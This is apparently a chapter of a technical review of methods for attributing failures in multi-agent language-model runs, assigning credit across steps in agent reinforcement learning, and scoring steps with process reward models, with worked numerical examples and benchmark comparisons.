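A mistake often becomes visible only when a later step uses its result. A judge that looks for the most obviously wrong step will then choose that later step instead of the one that contains the mistake. Two methods address this by working out which earlier steps' results each step used.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) begins by having a model describe how the task should be done. The model is given the task, the agents' roles and the wrong final answer, but not the agents' reasoning, because a team can be wrong and still produce a consistent log. The method then marks suspicious steps and labels whether a later one builds on an earlier one, repeats it, corrects it, ignores it or introduces a new error. It discards steps whose effects never reach the final answer, ranks the rest, and assesses whether correcting each of the top three would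 have produced the expected answer.

DeFA builds a similar map in two stages. It first records which steps in the log depend on each other, as a tool's result depends on the request or a calculation depends on the figure it used. It then picks out suspicious steps and traces how their effects spread. To handle long logs, it reads one segment in full alongside summaries of all the others.

In one Who&When run, a team of agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table that placed *Demon Slayer* tenth. At step 16, another agent left that film out and included the eleventh instead. The team answered five at step 19, but the correct count was six. DeFA linked the three steps and chose step 16, in agreement with the human label, because the comparison there was wrong even though the table was correct.

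Both methods outperform earlier ones on Who&When. FALAT's best scores were 46.0% on the short runs and 29.1% on the long ones, compared with 37.3% and 17.0% for an earlier method based on causal graphs. Depending on the judge model, DeFA found between 48.9% and 52.7% of the labelled steps over the whole dataset, 7.6 to 9.8 points more than the best of seven other methods.

FALAT's last place on LongRCA Bench is therefore surprising, but the ranking depends partly on the judge model. On the 200-run sample, FALAT scored 2.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 18.0% with Kimi K3. With Kimi K3 it beat all three basic procedures and came third, behind ECHO and RCTA. A method that needs many correct labels in a row may fail when the judge model is too weak to produce them. FALAT also relies on a clear expected answer, such as the answer to a factual question, and trip-planning tasks usually don't have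 one.

#### The lodging-price case

Zhang and colleagues do not report any method's answer for the Fort Lauderdale trip, but we can follow FALAT's procedure by hand. We start at the flat in the final itinerary and follow the links back to the lodging agent's recommendation at step 83, the agent's note at step 74 and the search result at step 72. The planner's budget and the verifier's approvals only pass the price on, so FALAT would trace the error back past them. It would discard the manager's arithmetic error because the manager corrected it.

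This path leads to step 74, but the human label is step 73. Step 73 contains the same misreading, but of a flat the team never booked. That error affects nothing after the comparison at step 83, so FALAT would probably discard it as a dead end. It would then score zero for the exact step, even though it would have explained the overspend correctly.

The judge model also has to recognize the price as a possible error. In the log, the flights and lodging cost $913, well within the $1,200 budget. Without TravelPlanner's pricing rule, a judge model has little reason to check the lodging price, and may well choose the manager's arithmetic as the decisive step instead.

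### Constraints, filters and repeated search

AgentRx (2026) is better suited to the lodging error, provided that somebody has written down the rule that the error breaks. AgentRx turns the requirements of a task into constraints, checks the steps against them and gives the judge a list of confirmed violations as specific evidence. A constraint that prices are nightly rates would flag step 73. In the Who&When tests by Deng and colleagues, AgentRx found between 35.9% and 39.7% of the labelled steps, one to seven percentage points more than halving did with the same judge models.

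A filter instead removes most of the log before it reaches the judge, so that irrelevant text does not affect the judgment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a small neural network called DuoTrace on successful runs. The network compresses and reconstructs each step, and the steps it reconstructs badly are likely to be unusual. The judge receives the most unusual 20% of steps, together with the steps that called them and the steps they called. Averaged over six ways of judging, the filter raised step accuracy on Who&When by 7.7 percentage points. GPT-5 improved the most, from 16.3% to 29.9%.

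A filter that selects unusual steps might discard an error that looks normal. For example, the lodging agent's incorrect note about a flat had the same form as a correct one.

Repeated search is meant to keep a judge from settling too early on a plausible answer. Raj and colleagues let the judge open files from the run and choose what to read. After its first answer, they told it three times to challenge its conclusion and look for evidence it had not yet examined. They asked a control group of judges only to reconsider.

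They tried this on 50 failures whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens. The judge had to identify what kind of error came first, but not the step where it occurred. Claude Opus 4.8's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the accuracy of the judge's answers with the share of real errors it finds, rose from 0.471 to 0.608. With the control, it reached only 0.479. For GPT-5.5, however, the method and the control both raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569, so asking it to reconsider was enough.

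The gains in locating errors were smaller. On 33 research runs where the judge had to find the earliest harmful passage, each model found it in only two more runs, a gain of about six points. But on the short Who&When runs, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.516 to 0.437, presumably because the judge had already read the whole log and the extra questions only led it to change correct answers.

On another set of long logs, Raj and colleagues found that repeated search worked better than a majority vote. Opus 4.8 scored 0.482 with one reading, 0.543 with repeated search and 0.430 with the majority answer from four separate readings. The four readings cost nearly twice as much as the repeated search. Separate readings can all miss the same evidence, and voting cannot correct for that.

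### Reading a model's internal states

A judge model's internal state may contain signs of an error even when the model gives the wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues looked for such signs in seven small open-weight models. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called hidden states. The researchers took the hidden state at the end of each step and trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to distinguish decisive steps from others. They took the step with the highest probe score as the answer.

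With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the probe found 47.6% of the labelled steps in the short Who&When runs, while the best prompt found 14.3%. On the long runs, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%. The researchers conclude that the models contain information about the decisive step that is missing from their answers. They then strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the decisive step and the parts that write the answer. On the short runs, this raised the accuracy of Qwen's answers to 30.2%.

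Some of the probe's advantage may come from training on labelled runs, which the prompted model did not have. It could have learned, for example, that decisive steps tend to come early. A frontier model with a simple prompt does as well as these probes, so probing may be most useful to someone who cannot send private logs to an outside company and has to run a small model locally.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that raw hidden states from a model's last layer hardly distinguish decisive steps from others. This need not contradict the probe results, since the probes could use any layer and learn which numbers to weigh. *ReCast* also extended the probe approach by training a larger network on selected layers, using 1,044 successful and 1,496 failed runs. The network beat the best earlier method by 5.7 points on the short Who&When runs and 9.2 points on the long ones.

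### Learning from failed runs

Labelling decisive steps takes expert time, but a program can often detect that a run has failed. In October 2026, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues presented SOAP, a method that learns from failed runs without labels showing where they went wrong.

SOAP assumes that most steps are ordinary, even in a failed run. It collects the hidden states of all the steps and finds patterns in them. The most common patterns tend to reflect things like writing style, and the rarest are mostly noise, so SOAP uses only the patterns in between. Let q be the average strength of these patterns in a step. Decisive steps tend to have a low q, so SOAP scores each step as S = 1/q, with a tiny constant added to q to avoid division by zero.

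Later steps can look even stranger than the original error because they build on it. SOAP therefore passes some of their score back:

S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ

Here Bᵢ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how strongly the model attends to step i when it reads them, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a wrong note scores 2, and the only later step is the final answer, which depends on the note and scores 3. With γ = 0.6, the note's score rises to 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8. The answer's score stays at 3 because nothing follows it, so SOAP now chooses the note.

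With a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found 47.6% of the labelled steps in the short Who&When runs and 34.5% in the long ones. The best competing method with the same model found 39.7% and 21.8%. Passing scores back added more than eight percentage points on the short runs but only about one on the long runs, where one would expect it to help most.

The method still uses some labels. The researchers chose settings such as γ and the band of patterns using labelled runs from 20% of each dataset, which is about 25 of the short Who&When runs. SOAP also reads at most 8,192 tokens at a time and drops the oldest steps when the text is too long. An average LongRCA log has around 45,000 tokens, assuming about four characters per token, so the original error would often no longer be in the model's input by the time it read the consequences.

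AgenTracer (2025) instead creates labelled failures automatically. It replaces steps in failed runs to see which correction makes the run succeed, and plants errors in successful runs. It then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on these examples with reinforcement learning. In the tests of the DuoTrace filter, this model found 37.3% of the labelled steps in the short runs of Who&When and 20.7% in the long ones. Its overall score was 32.1%, about the same as the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 with a simple prompt.

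Labels made by replacing steps have the advantage that someone has tested the cause. Planted errors also have a known origin, but they may be too easy to find. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains more than 12,000 runs with planted errors. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2 found 69.7% of the errors in a sample of these runs when it read each run all at once, but only 17.9% in the original Who&When. The runs with planted errors are also shorter, at 7.5 steps on average, so length may explain part of the difference, as in the comparison with LongRCA Bench. Still, a model trained on planted errors may be less prepared for the subtler mistakes that agents make on their own.

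### A plausible story is not a tested cause

FALAT and DeFA both use a language model to judge whether correcting a step would have saved the run. This is a causal question, but the model answers it by predicting the rest of the run. When Ma and colleagues re-ran Who&When failures to test explanations of them, few explanations held up, although most of the tests were inconclusive. A high benchmark score shows that the model agrees with people who also read the log, and those people may have found the same wrong explanation convincing.

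People also disagree about the labels. When two annotators of LongRCA Bench labeled the same run, they chose the same step in only 40.3% of cases. RCTA's 24.1% looks less poor beside this figure, but 40.3% is not a strict upper limit because experts settled the disagreements before the final scoring. The disagreement does not seem to affect which method ranks first. Zhang and colleagues rescored the methods 10,000 times on 294 runs, picking one annotator's label per run at random each time, and RCTA always had the highest step accuracy.

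An unproven explanation can still be useful. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a system that turns lessons from past runs into written advice for an agent. The agent's accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with the system's usual lessons. A developer can also treat the judge's answer as a place to start reading. If they read the step RCTA names and the five on either side, they would read 11 steps instead of about 156, and those 11 would include the labelled step in 37.4% of LongRCA runs.

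Reading the log cannot uncover some causes because the log does not contain them. Raj and colleagues point out that many commercial models do not expose their reasoning, so an agent may go wrong in reasoning that nobody can read. The first bad action in the log is then the earliest visible consequence of that hidden mistake.

Most of these methods also assume that every failure has exactly one decisive step. Rafi and colleagues define the target more generally, as the smallest set of steps whose correction would produce the expected result. For the trip with the wrong flight and the over-budget flat, that set contains both bookings. But they focus on single-step cases because the datasets have one label per run. Only the earlier booking would count as correct on LongRCA Bench.

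## Dividing one outcome among many steps in training

An agent in training can attempt the same task many times, so the training program can compare successful runs with failed ones instead of relying on a single log.

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026. Fifty-six propose a way of assigning credit, and the other 13 supply related signals, such as extra rewards. Forty of the papers deal at least partly with single agents, and six with teams. Most of the methods are meant to improve on GRPO, which gives every step of a run the same credit.

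### GRPO

In GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, the agent attempts a task several times and the program compares each result with the group's average. If R_i is the outcome of run i, μ the average outcome and σ the standard deviation, every step of run i receives the credit

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

Suppose two of eight runs succeed. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Every step of a successful run receives 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and every step of a failed run receives −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If a failed run consists of 40 good steps and one fatal mistake, all 41 steps receive −0.58, while each step of a pointless detour in a successful run receives +1.73.

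This is correct on average, even though it looks crude. In the invented figures for the lodging case, the agent has a 45% chance of success before it writes the note, 60% after a correct note and 10% after a wrong one. If we skip the division by σ, as some versions do, a success gets 1 − 0.45 = +0.55 and a failure gets −0.45. Correct notes therefore average 0.6 × 0.55 − 0.4 × 0.45 = +0.15, and wrong notes average 0.1 × 0.55 − 0.9 × 0.45 = −0.35. These averages equal the advantages of the two actions.

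The credit for a single correct note is noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.49, more than three times its average of 0.15. Estimating that average with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 100 runs with a correct note. A step that makes no difference, such as formatting a date, should have zero credit on average, but in any one run it gets the same large positive or negative credit as the other steps. Each additional step of this kind adds more noise.

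Zhang estimates at one point that the signal for each action in a 100-turn run is about 100 times weaker, relative to the noise, than in a single-turn answer. The survey's safer claim, made elsewhere, is that no such multiplier holds in general, because the noise also depends on how the actions and outcomes vary together.

In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the noise in credit using ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and looked for actions that the agent repeated in the same state in different runs. At the worst point in training, more than 40% of these actions received positive credit in some runs and negative credit in others. Some of this conflict is unavoidable, because even the best action sometimes precedes a failure. After training, the agent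 succeeded in 76.7% of tasks that need at most four actions, but only 53.5% of those that need more than seven.

With GRPO, the agent also learns nothing from a group in which every run fails, because every result then equals the average. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that early in training, 96.5% of a small model's runs failed and 85.6% of the groups contained no success. If every run had the same 3.5% chance of success, only about 75% of groups of eight would contain none. The successes were probably concentrated in the easier tasks, so the hard ones gave the agent even less to learn from.

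### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GiGPO, a method from 2025, adds a comparison between actions that the agent took from the same state in different runs. The program looks for steps at which the agent received the same observation, such as the same web page. For each of these steps it adds up the rewards that followed, counting later rewards for less, and compares the total g with the totals for the other steps in that state:

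A_step = (g − μ_state) / σ_state

The final credit is the GRPO credit plus a fixed multiple of this number.

Suppose four of the eight runs reach the same product page. Two choose the right size and succeed, and two choose the wrong size and fail. If we ignore the discount for delay, the right choice receives +1 and the wrong one −1. The other four runs all reach another page, and none recovers from it. Their totals there are all zero, so the step credit is also zero. GiGPO therefore adds no further penalty for ordinary actions in a run that was already lost.

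But it cannot reward a good step in a failed run. If the agent earns a reward only for success, every step of a failed run has a total reward of zero, which is never above the average. At best, the step credit is zero, which leaves the step with its GRPO credit of −0.58.

GiGPO also depends on states that recur. Two runs may begin on the same page, but after an hour of work they will probably have produced different files and notes. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that identical observations can follow different histories. An agent that has already compared prices is in a better position on a product page than one that has not. A later method, HGPO, therefore takes the preceding steps into account when forming groups.

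### The change in predicted success

Another approach is to predict the chance of success at every point in the run and give each step credit for the change:

credit_t = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Suppose a run has four steps. The predicted chance of success is 0.60 at the start, 0.62, 0.15 and 0.12 after the first three steps, and 0 after the fourth because the run has failed. The credits are +0.02, −0.47, −0.03 and −0.12. They add up to −0.60, the difference between the final result and the first prediction, because the predictions in between cancel out. The second step gets most of the blame, and the first keeps a small positive credit even though the run failed.

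This number, which researchers call a temporal difference, also includes luck in the environment's response. Suppose the second step was a request to a booking site that is down one time in ten. When the site responds, the chance of success rises to about 0.67, and when it is down, the chance falls to 0.15. The average is 0.62, the same as before the request, so the request has an advantage of zero. But in this run the site was down, so the request's temporal difference is −0.47. A developer who looked only at this run would blame a harmless action, but over many runs the frequent small gains and rare large losses cancel out.

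The scores also depend on the scale used. IGPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, uses the change in the logarithm of the predicted chance. On that scale, the second step receives ln(0.15 / 0.62) = −1.42. The last step has no finite score, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If the final prediction were 0.01, the last step would receive ln(0.01 / 0.12) = −2.48 and become the worst step in the run.

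#### Good predictions and bad rankings

The predictions often come from a critic, a model that learns from earlier runs what result to expect from each point. PPO, an older training method than GRPO, uses one. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, used ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop, to test whether a PPO critic ranks better actions above worse ones. At selected points in the runs, they sampled several possible actions and continued the run several times from each. They ranked the actions by average result and used this as a reference to check the critic's ranking.

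The critic's rankings were less accurate at points farther from the end of the run. For the farthest third of points, they were close to random. The critic also predicted results less accurately there, but the worse rankings were the more serious problem because training depends on choosing between actions.

A critic can predict success well overall and still rank actions badly. Suppose, for example, the true chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across all the points, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05. The critic then accounts for 97% of the variation. But if two actions from the same point have chances of success that differ by 0.02, it ranks them correctly only 61% of the time. Early in a long run, many actions may differ by this little because the agent still has time to recover.

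Small differences also make the reference ranking less certain, because averages over a few continuations can easily come out in the wrong order. So part of the decline may come from the test rather than the critic.

#### SCALE

SCALE, the method that Liu and colleagues developed in response, trains the critic to predict the chance of finishing the task as well as the total reward. It then combines the changes in predicted success over several steps. If δ_t is the change at step t, the success-based credit is

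A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

where λ is between 0 and 1. For the four-step run, the credits would be:

| Step | Predicted success | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 → 0.62 | +0.02 | −0.24 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 0.62 → 0.15 | −0.47 | −0.52 | −0.62 |
| 3 | 0.15 → 0.12 | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.12 → 0 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

With λ = 0, each step's credit depends entirely on the predictions just before and after it. With λ = 1, the credit is the final result minus the prediction before the step, so errors in later predictions don't affect it, but everything that goes wrong later also lowers the first step's credit.

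The choice had a large effect on AppWorld, which tests agents in simulated phone and web apps. A model with 8 billion parameters averaged 49.1% with SCALE, 44.0% without the success-based credit, and only 31.1% with credit based on single changes (λ = 0), so poor step credit gave worse results than no step credit.

SCALE also gives the success-based credit less weight when the critic's predictions are poor. One of its two checks compares the critic's squared error with that of always predicting the current success rate. If 25% of runs succeed, always predicting 0.25 gives an average squared error of 0.1875, and the credit gets zero weight unless the critic's error is lower. Without this weighting, the AppWorld average fell to 45.8%.

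### Using hindsight

A completed run contains information that was not available halfway through, and hindsight methods use it to revise the credit for earlier steps. The basic idea follows from Bayes' rule:

P(a | s, success) / P(a | s) = Q(s,a) / V(s)

If an action is more common in successful runs than in all runs that pass through the state, it is better than the agent's usual behaviour there. In the lodging example, the agent writes a correct note in 70% of all runs but in 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.45, or 93%, of the successful ones. The second share is 1.33 times the first, the same ratio as 0.60 / 0.45. The comparison can mislead if the log omits something that affected both the action and the result, as in the earlier missing-screenshots example.

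HCAPO (2026) applies hindsight to language-model agents. According to Zhang, a language model reads the completed run and generates alternative continuations for each turn, so the program does not have to restart the environment. CriticSearch, also in the survey, gives a separate model the correct answer and the whole search, and that model judges how much each query helped.

These judgements are still predictions. As Zhang points out, knowing how a run ended is not enough to separate luck from the effect of an action. A model told that the Fort Lauderdale trip went over budget may mark every lodging decision as a mistake, including reasonable ones.

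The measured gains from HCAPO are small. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues report 87.0% on ALFWorld, compared with 86.7% for GiGPO, a difference well within the variation between repeats. On WebShop, HCAPO scores 68.5% and GiGPO scores 65.0%.

### Rewards for milestones and transitions

Wang and colleagues' method, BEACON, rewards intermediate results. A program detects milestones from changes in the environment, such as the agent picking up an object, and divides each run into segments at them. The step that reaches a milestone gets a full reward, and each earlier step in that segment gets 5% less than the one after it. The program then takes the average reward per step among the runs that reached the same milestone, subtracts it from each step's reward, and adds the result to the GRPO credit.

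BEACON can give positive credit to steps in a failed run. In one failed ALFWorld run, the agent reached two milestones before it went wrong. GRPO gave every action −2.50, and GiGPO gave one of the milestones −4.00 because it compared that step with steps from successful runs. BEACON gave the milestones +0.51.

BEACON's rule credits a step for being close to the milestone, regardless of how much the step contributed. Suppose the full reward is 1, and one run reaches a milestone in five steps and another in ten. The average reward per step is 0.85. The final step in each run receives +0.15, but the opening steps receive −0.04 and −0.22 respectively. If the agent opens the right drawer in its first step and picks up the object inside in its last, the pickup gets more credit than opening the drawer, even though the pickup is routine.

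Even so, BEACON raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 72.8% with GRPO to 91.4%, and from 53.5% to 92.9% on tasks that need more than seven actions. When Wang and colleagues divided the runs at random positions instead of real milestones, overall success was only 74.2%. When they removed the GRPO part of the credit, success fell to 23.4%, because the agent could earn rewards for milestones on runs that ended in failure.

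BEACON assumes that once an agent has reached a milestone, the rest of the run depends mainly on the current state and not on how the agent got there. This is reasonable for a simulated kitchen, where how the agent found an apple doesn't matter once it is holding it. The assumption is riskier for office work. If choosing a flat had been a milestone in the lodging case, the program would have rewarded the steps that led to the choice, including misreading the price.

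#### TRCA

TRCA rewards individual transitions, each consisting of an action and the change it produces. Before training, a language model writes a rubric for each type of task. The criteria reward the agent for finding relevant information or completing a required operation, and penalize invalid actions. During training, the program applies the rubric without calling a judge model. For each step, it adds up the rewards from that step onwards. It then compares the totals for steps taken in similar states, as in GiGPO, and adds the result to the GRPO credit.

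One part of the reward counts every time the agent meets a criterion, and the other, which has a weight of 0.8 in the main experiments, counts only the first time. If a criterion is worth 0.2 points, the agent earns the full 0.2 the first time it meets the criterion and 0.04 each time after that. Before the discount for delay, five repeats therefore earn as much as meeting a new criterion of the same value. But when Zhang and colleagues counted only first times, success on ALFWorld fell from 92.0% to 88.3%.

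These rules provide a signal even when no run succeeds. Zhang and colleagues had people and a language model examine the actions in failed runs, and 72.2% of them showed something useful, such as a correctly executed operation. On tasks that involve moving two objects, TRCA reached 69.2% success after 3,840 runs, while GRPO reached 46.7% after 6,400.

Besides dividing an outcome among steps, BEACON and TRCA add rewards for events that their designers consider progress, so their gains over GRPO come partly from extra information about the task. If that information is wrong, TRCA has little to correct it early in training, because the whole-run credit is zero in every group without a success.

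### Mixing whole-run and per-step credit

Whole-run credit is noisy but reflects what the user wants, and per-step credit is more specific but depends on the quality of the comparison. GACA, the method proposed in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, changes the mixture from step to step:

A = (1 − w) × A_run + w × A_step

The per-step part is the same as in GiGPO. The weight w depends on how surprising the agent's response was, meaning how low a probability the model gave the words it produced. The program divides this surprise by the run's average to get a ratio c, and sets w = 0.5 + 0.25c, up to a maximum of 1. A response of average surprise gets a weight of 0.75. One at least twice as surprising gets a weight of 1, so its credit comes only from the per-step comparison.

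Suppose a step in a failed run has a whole-run credit of −0.58 and a per-step credit of zero, because no other run recovered from that state either. At average surprise, its final credit is 0.25 × (−0.58), or about −0.14. At twice the average surprise, the final credit is zero, so the mixture can remove the whole-run penalty completely, unlike GiGPO's sum.

The method uses surprise because an agent may be less certain at points where it has a real choice. To test this, the researchers sampled 32 new responses at each of 64 points. Two responses led to different actions 17.9% of the time at the more surprising points and 10.4% at the others. This does not show that the choice of action affected the result.

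With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, whole-run credit alone gave 85.9% success, per-step credit alone 84.6%, the best fixed mixture 93.1% and GACA 96.9%. When the researchers shuffled GACA's surprise scores within each run, success fell to 88.5%. This is a good control because it keeps the same weights and changes only which steps they apply to. However, the main result for each model size comes from a single trained model, and the reported variation covers repeated tests of that model, not repeated training.

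### Comparing the gains

The four new methods share two benchmarks and a base model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows each study's own success rates, as percentages. Some of the baselines come from earlier papers.

| Method | ALFWorld: GRPO | GiGPO | New method | WebShop: GRPO | GiGPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEACON | 72.8 | 86.1 | 91.4 | 56.8 | 65.0 | 75.6 |
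| TRCA | 77.9 | 86.7 | 92.0 | 71.4 | 65.0 | 78.4 |
| SCALE | 72.8 | 86.1 | 93.4 | 56.8 | 65.0 | 78.1 |
| GACA | 72.8 | 86.7 | 96.9 | 56.8 | 67.4 | 81.0 |

All four methods score higher than both baselines, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline's score. In the TRCA study, GRPO scored 71.4% on WebShop, 14.6 points more than in the other three studies, and beat GiGPO. BEACON's lead over GRPO would shrink from 18.8 points to 4.2 if the higher score were correct. The other three studies report the same GRPO score to the decimal, so their figures probably come from the same original training runs and are not independent evidence.

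Changes outside the credit method can affect scores just as much. With updated software and a longer history in the agent's prompt, GiGPO scored 93.3% on ALFWorld, nearly seven points above its original result and about level with SCALE.

Larger models have less room to improve on ALFWorld. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with SCALE scored 97.4% there, compared with 94.5% for the best earlier method. SCALE's largest gain over the strongest baseline was on WebShop, where it scored 83.8% and BEACON scored 79.7%.

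Zhang removed a table of reported gains from the survey because the studies used different models, data and budgets. Of the 42 papers the survey examined in detail, only one of 15 on reasoning and nine of 27 on agents reported repeated training. These papers were not a random sample, so the proportions may differ across the field.

### From 30 turns to a day of work

According to Zhang, researchers have evaluated current methods on runs of about 5 to 30 turns. Runs on the benchmarks above were in line with this. Agents trained with SCALE took an average of 19.1 steps on ALFWorld and 6.9 on WebShop, and the AppWorld runs stopped after at most ten steps. The average run in LongRCA Bench has 156 steps, and a day of work can involve many more.

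The results are therefore weak evidence about whether the same methods would work on tasks that last a full day. States would recur less often, which weakens GiGPO, TRCA and GACA, because all three compare steps taken in the same or similar states. Most steps would be far from the end of the task, and the PPO critic's rankings were close to random for such steps. Complete successes would probably be rarer, so more groups would give GRPO nothing to learn from. BEACON's milestones do not depend on recurring states or complete successes, but someone has to define them for work that may have no clear stages.

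Training would also take far longer. The smaller GACA model trained for 300 updates of 128 runs each (eight runs on each of 16 tasks), or 38,400 runs in total. At about 372 seconds per update, this took 31 hours. If every run lasted a day, 300 updates would take at least 300 days, even with all 128 runs of an update in parallel.

Zhang expects hierarchical methods to be the most promising for such work. They first assign credit to large parts of a job, such as the stages of a plan, and then divide it among the actions in each part. ArCHer, an early example from 2024, uses a critic to score whole turns, while a separate process trains the model's choice of words within each turn. Most hierarchies have only two levels, which may be too few for a project with stages, tasks and hundreds of actions. Nobody has yet worked out systematically whether a fixed budget is better spent on more runs with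 crude credit or fewer runs with precise credit.

### Whether better training shows that the credit was right

An agent can improve even if the credit for individual steps is wrong. GRPO assigns the wrong credit to most steps in any one run, but the errors partly cancel over many runs. Extra rewards can also help an agent explore or finish sooner without showing which action caused a particular success.

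Good training results cannot show whether the credit given to each action is accurate. If the program adds the same number to the credit of every action in a state, the average update does not change, because the agent cannot make all its options more likely at once. In the lodging example, the correct note has an advantage of +0.15 and the wrong one −0.35. Adding 0.35 to both gives +0.50 and 0. The agent would learn the same thing on average, but a developer reading the second pair of numbers would conclude that the wrong note did no harm.

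The credits could be checked directly by applying the re-run tests described earlier to a sample of steps and comparing the measured effects with the credits. Testing 30 steps, with 40 re-runs of the original action and 40 of the alternative at each step, would take 2,400 re-runs, about 6% of the number that GACA used for training. The sample would have to include steps far from the end of the run, since the PPO critic did worst there.

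The ranking test by Liu and colleagues comes close to this, because it compares a critic's scores with the results of real continuations. They report that SCALE improved action ranking and that the new critic accounts for more of the variation in returns on all five benchmarks. However, their own test of the PPO critic shows why accounting for more of that variation is not enough.

To show that better credit caused an improvement in training, researchers would need to change only the credit, keeping the model, data, number of runs and software the same, and repeat the training several times. A shuffled control like GACA's would then show whether it matters which steps receive the credit. Even a clear result would apply only to training. To explain one failed run with the same numbers, a developer would still have to test them by re-running from the steps that received the blame.

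## Models that score each step

A process reward model scores the individual steps of a run. It takes the task, the log so far and a candidate step, and outputs a number. In mathematics, the number is usually the probability q that the step is correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm of q as a training reward, so a step with q = 0.9 earns −0.11 and a step with q = 0.1 earns −2.30. An outcome reward model instead gives a single score to the finished run.

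Developers can use step scores to choose among several next actions or several complete attempts, to stop a run that is going badly, to train the agent, or to look for the step that caused a run to fail. A scorer may be good enough for one of these uses but not another. For example, if a scorer marks 1% of good steps as bad, the errors hardly matter to a developer looking for suspicious steps in the log of a failed run. But if the harness stops the agent at the first bad score, it will stop 78% of flawless 150-step runs.

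Some scorers also use the tool's reply to score an action. The reply provides more evidence, but it arrives only after the action has run, so these scorers cannot prevent the agent from sending a wrong e-mail.

### Where the training signal comes from

The most direct way to get step labels is to have people label each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared step labels with outcome labels on primary-school math problems. Both led to about the same share of correct final answers, and outcome labels took less work. Getting correct reasoning as well required step labels or a reward model that imitated them.

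A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) found that step supervision also gave better final answers. The study used harder, competition-level problems, a stronger model and far more labels (about 800,000), which probably explains why the results differ. On an easy problem, a correct answer is fairly good evidence that the steps were correct too, so labelling them adds less.

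Re-runs can replace the human labels. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a program re-runs the agent several times from the point after each step, then labels the step 1 if any re-run succeeds and 0 if none does. This rule discards how often the re-runs succeed. In the invented figures for the lodging case, the run succeeds 10% of the time after a wrong note and 60% of the time after a correct one. With 16 re-runs, at least one succeeds 81% of the time after the wrong note and almost always after the correct one, so both notes would usually be labelled 1. At 16 re-runs per step, labelling every step of one 150-step run would also take 2,400 re-runs.

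The signals that are easiest to collect come from finished runs or from training. A program can use each run's outcome, such as a test result or a person's decision to merge the agent's code, to score the steps before it. It can also compare a model before and after reinforcement learning to find which actions the training made more likely.

### What counts as a good step

Lines in a proof are right or wrong, but an agent's steps are harder to judge. A search that finds nothing may still have been worth trying. An agent can go back after clicking the wrong link, but other mistakes, such as deleting a file, may be impossible to undo.

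Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, therefore used three labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs:

- +1 for a correct step that advances the task, including one that repairs an earlier mistake.
- 0 for a reasonable step with little effect, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead.
- −1 for a wrong or harmful step, such as inventing evidence or repeating a failed action without changing anything.

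Five models, from a small Qwen3 to GPT-5, each attempted the same 200 tasks. The tasks involved answering questions with search tools, calling software functions and serving simulated customers.

Once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. In the lodging case, the original note, the planner's budget and the verifier's approvals would all get −1. The labels therefore distinguish the source of an error from its consequences only through the first −1 in the run.

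Two experts labelled each run independently, agreeing on 89.1% of steps (kappa 0.767), and then settled their disagreements. They could see official solutions and labels from three language models, which might have influenced them. A different group labelled 100 of the runs without the models' labels and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models' labels mostly made the work easier, but the five-point difference is also consistent with some influence.

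They also found that 62.6% of steps in failed GAIA runs were incorrect, and they take such figures as evidence that runs fail because mistakes accumulate. But one early error could produce the same pattern, since the labelling rule marks every step that depends on it as incorrect.

#### How well models assign the labels

Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as scorers, none newer than early 2026. They measured how often a model gave a step the right label, and how often it found the first error in a run. If a run had no errors, they counted the model's answer as correct if it found none.

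| Scorer | Right step label | Right first error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

Based on the benchmark's averages, a scorer that gave every step +1 would be right about 63% of the time. Eight of the 20 models did worse. Even the better models gave +1 too often, and they had the most trouble with neutral steps. Whether a search was useful may depend on what the agent does with the results, which the scorer can't tell from the search alone.

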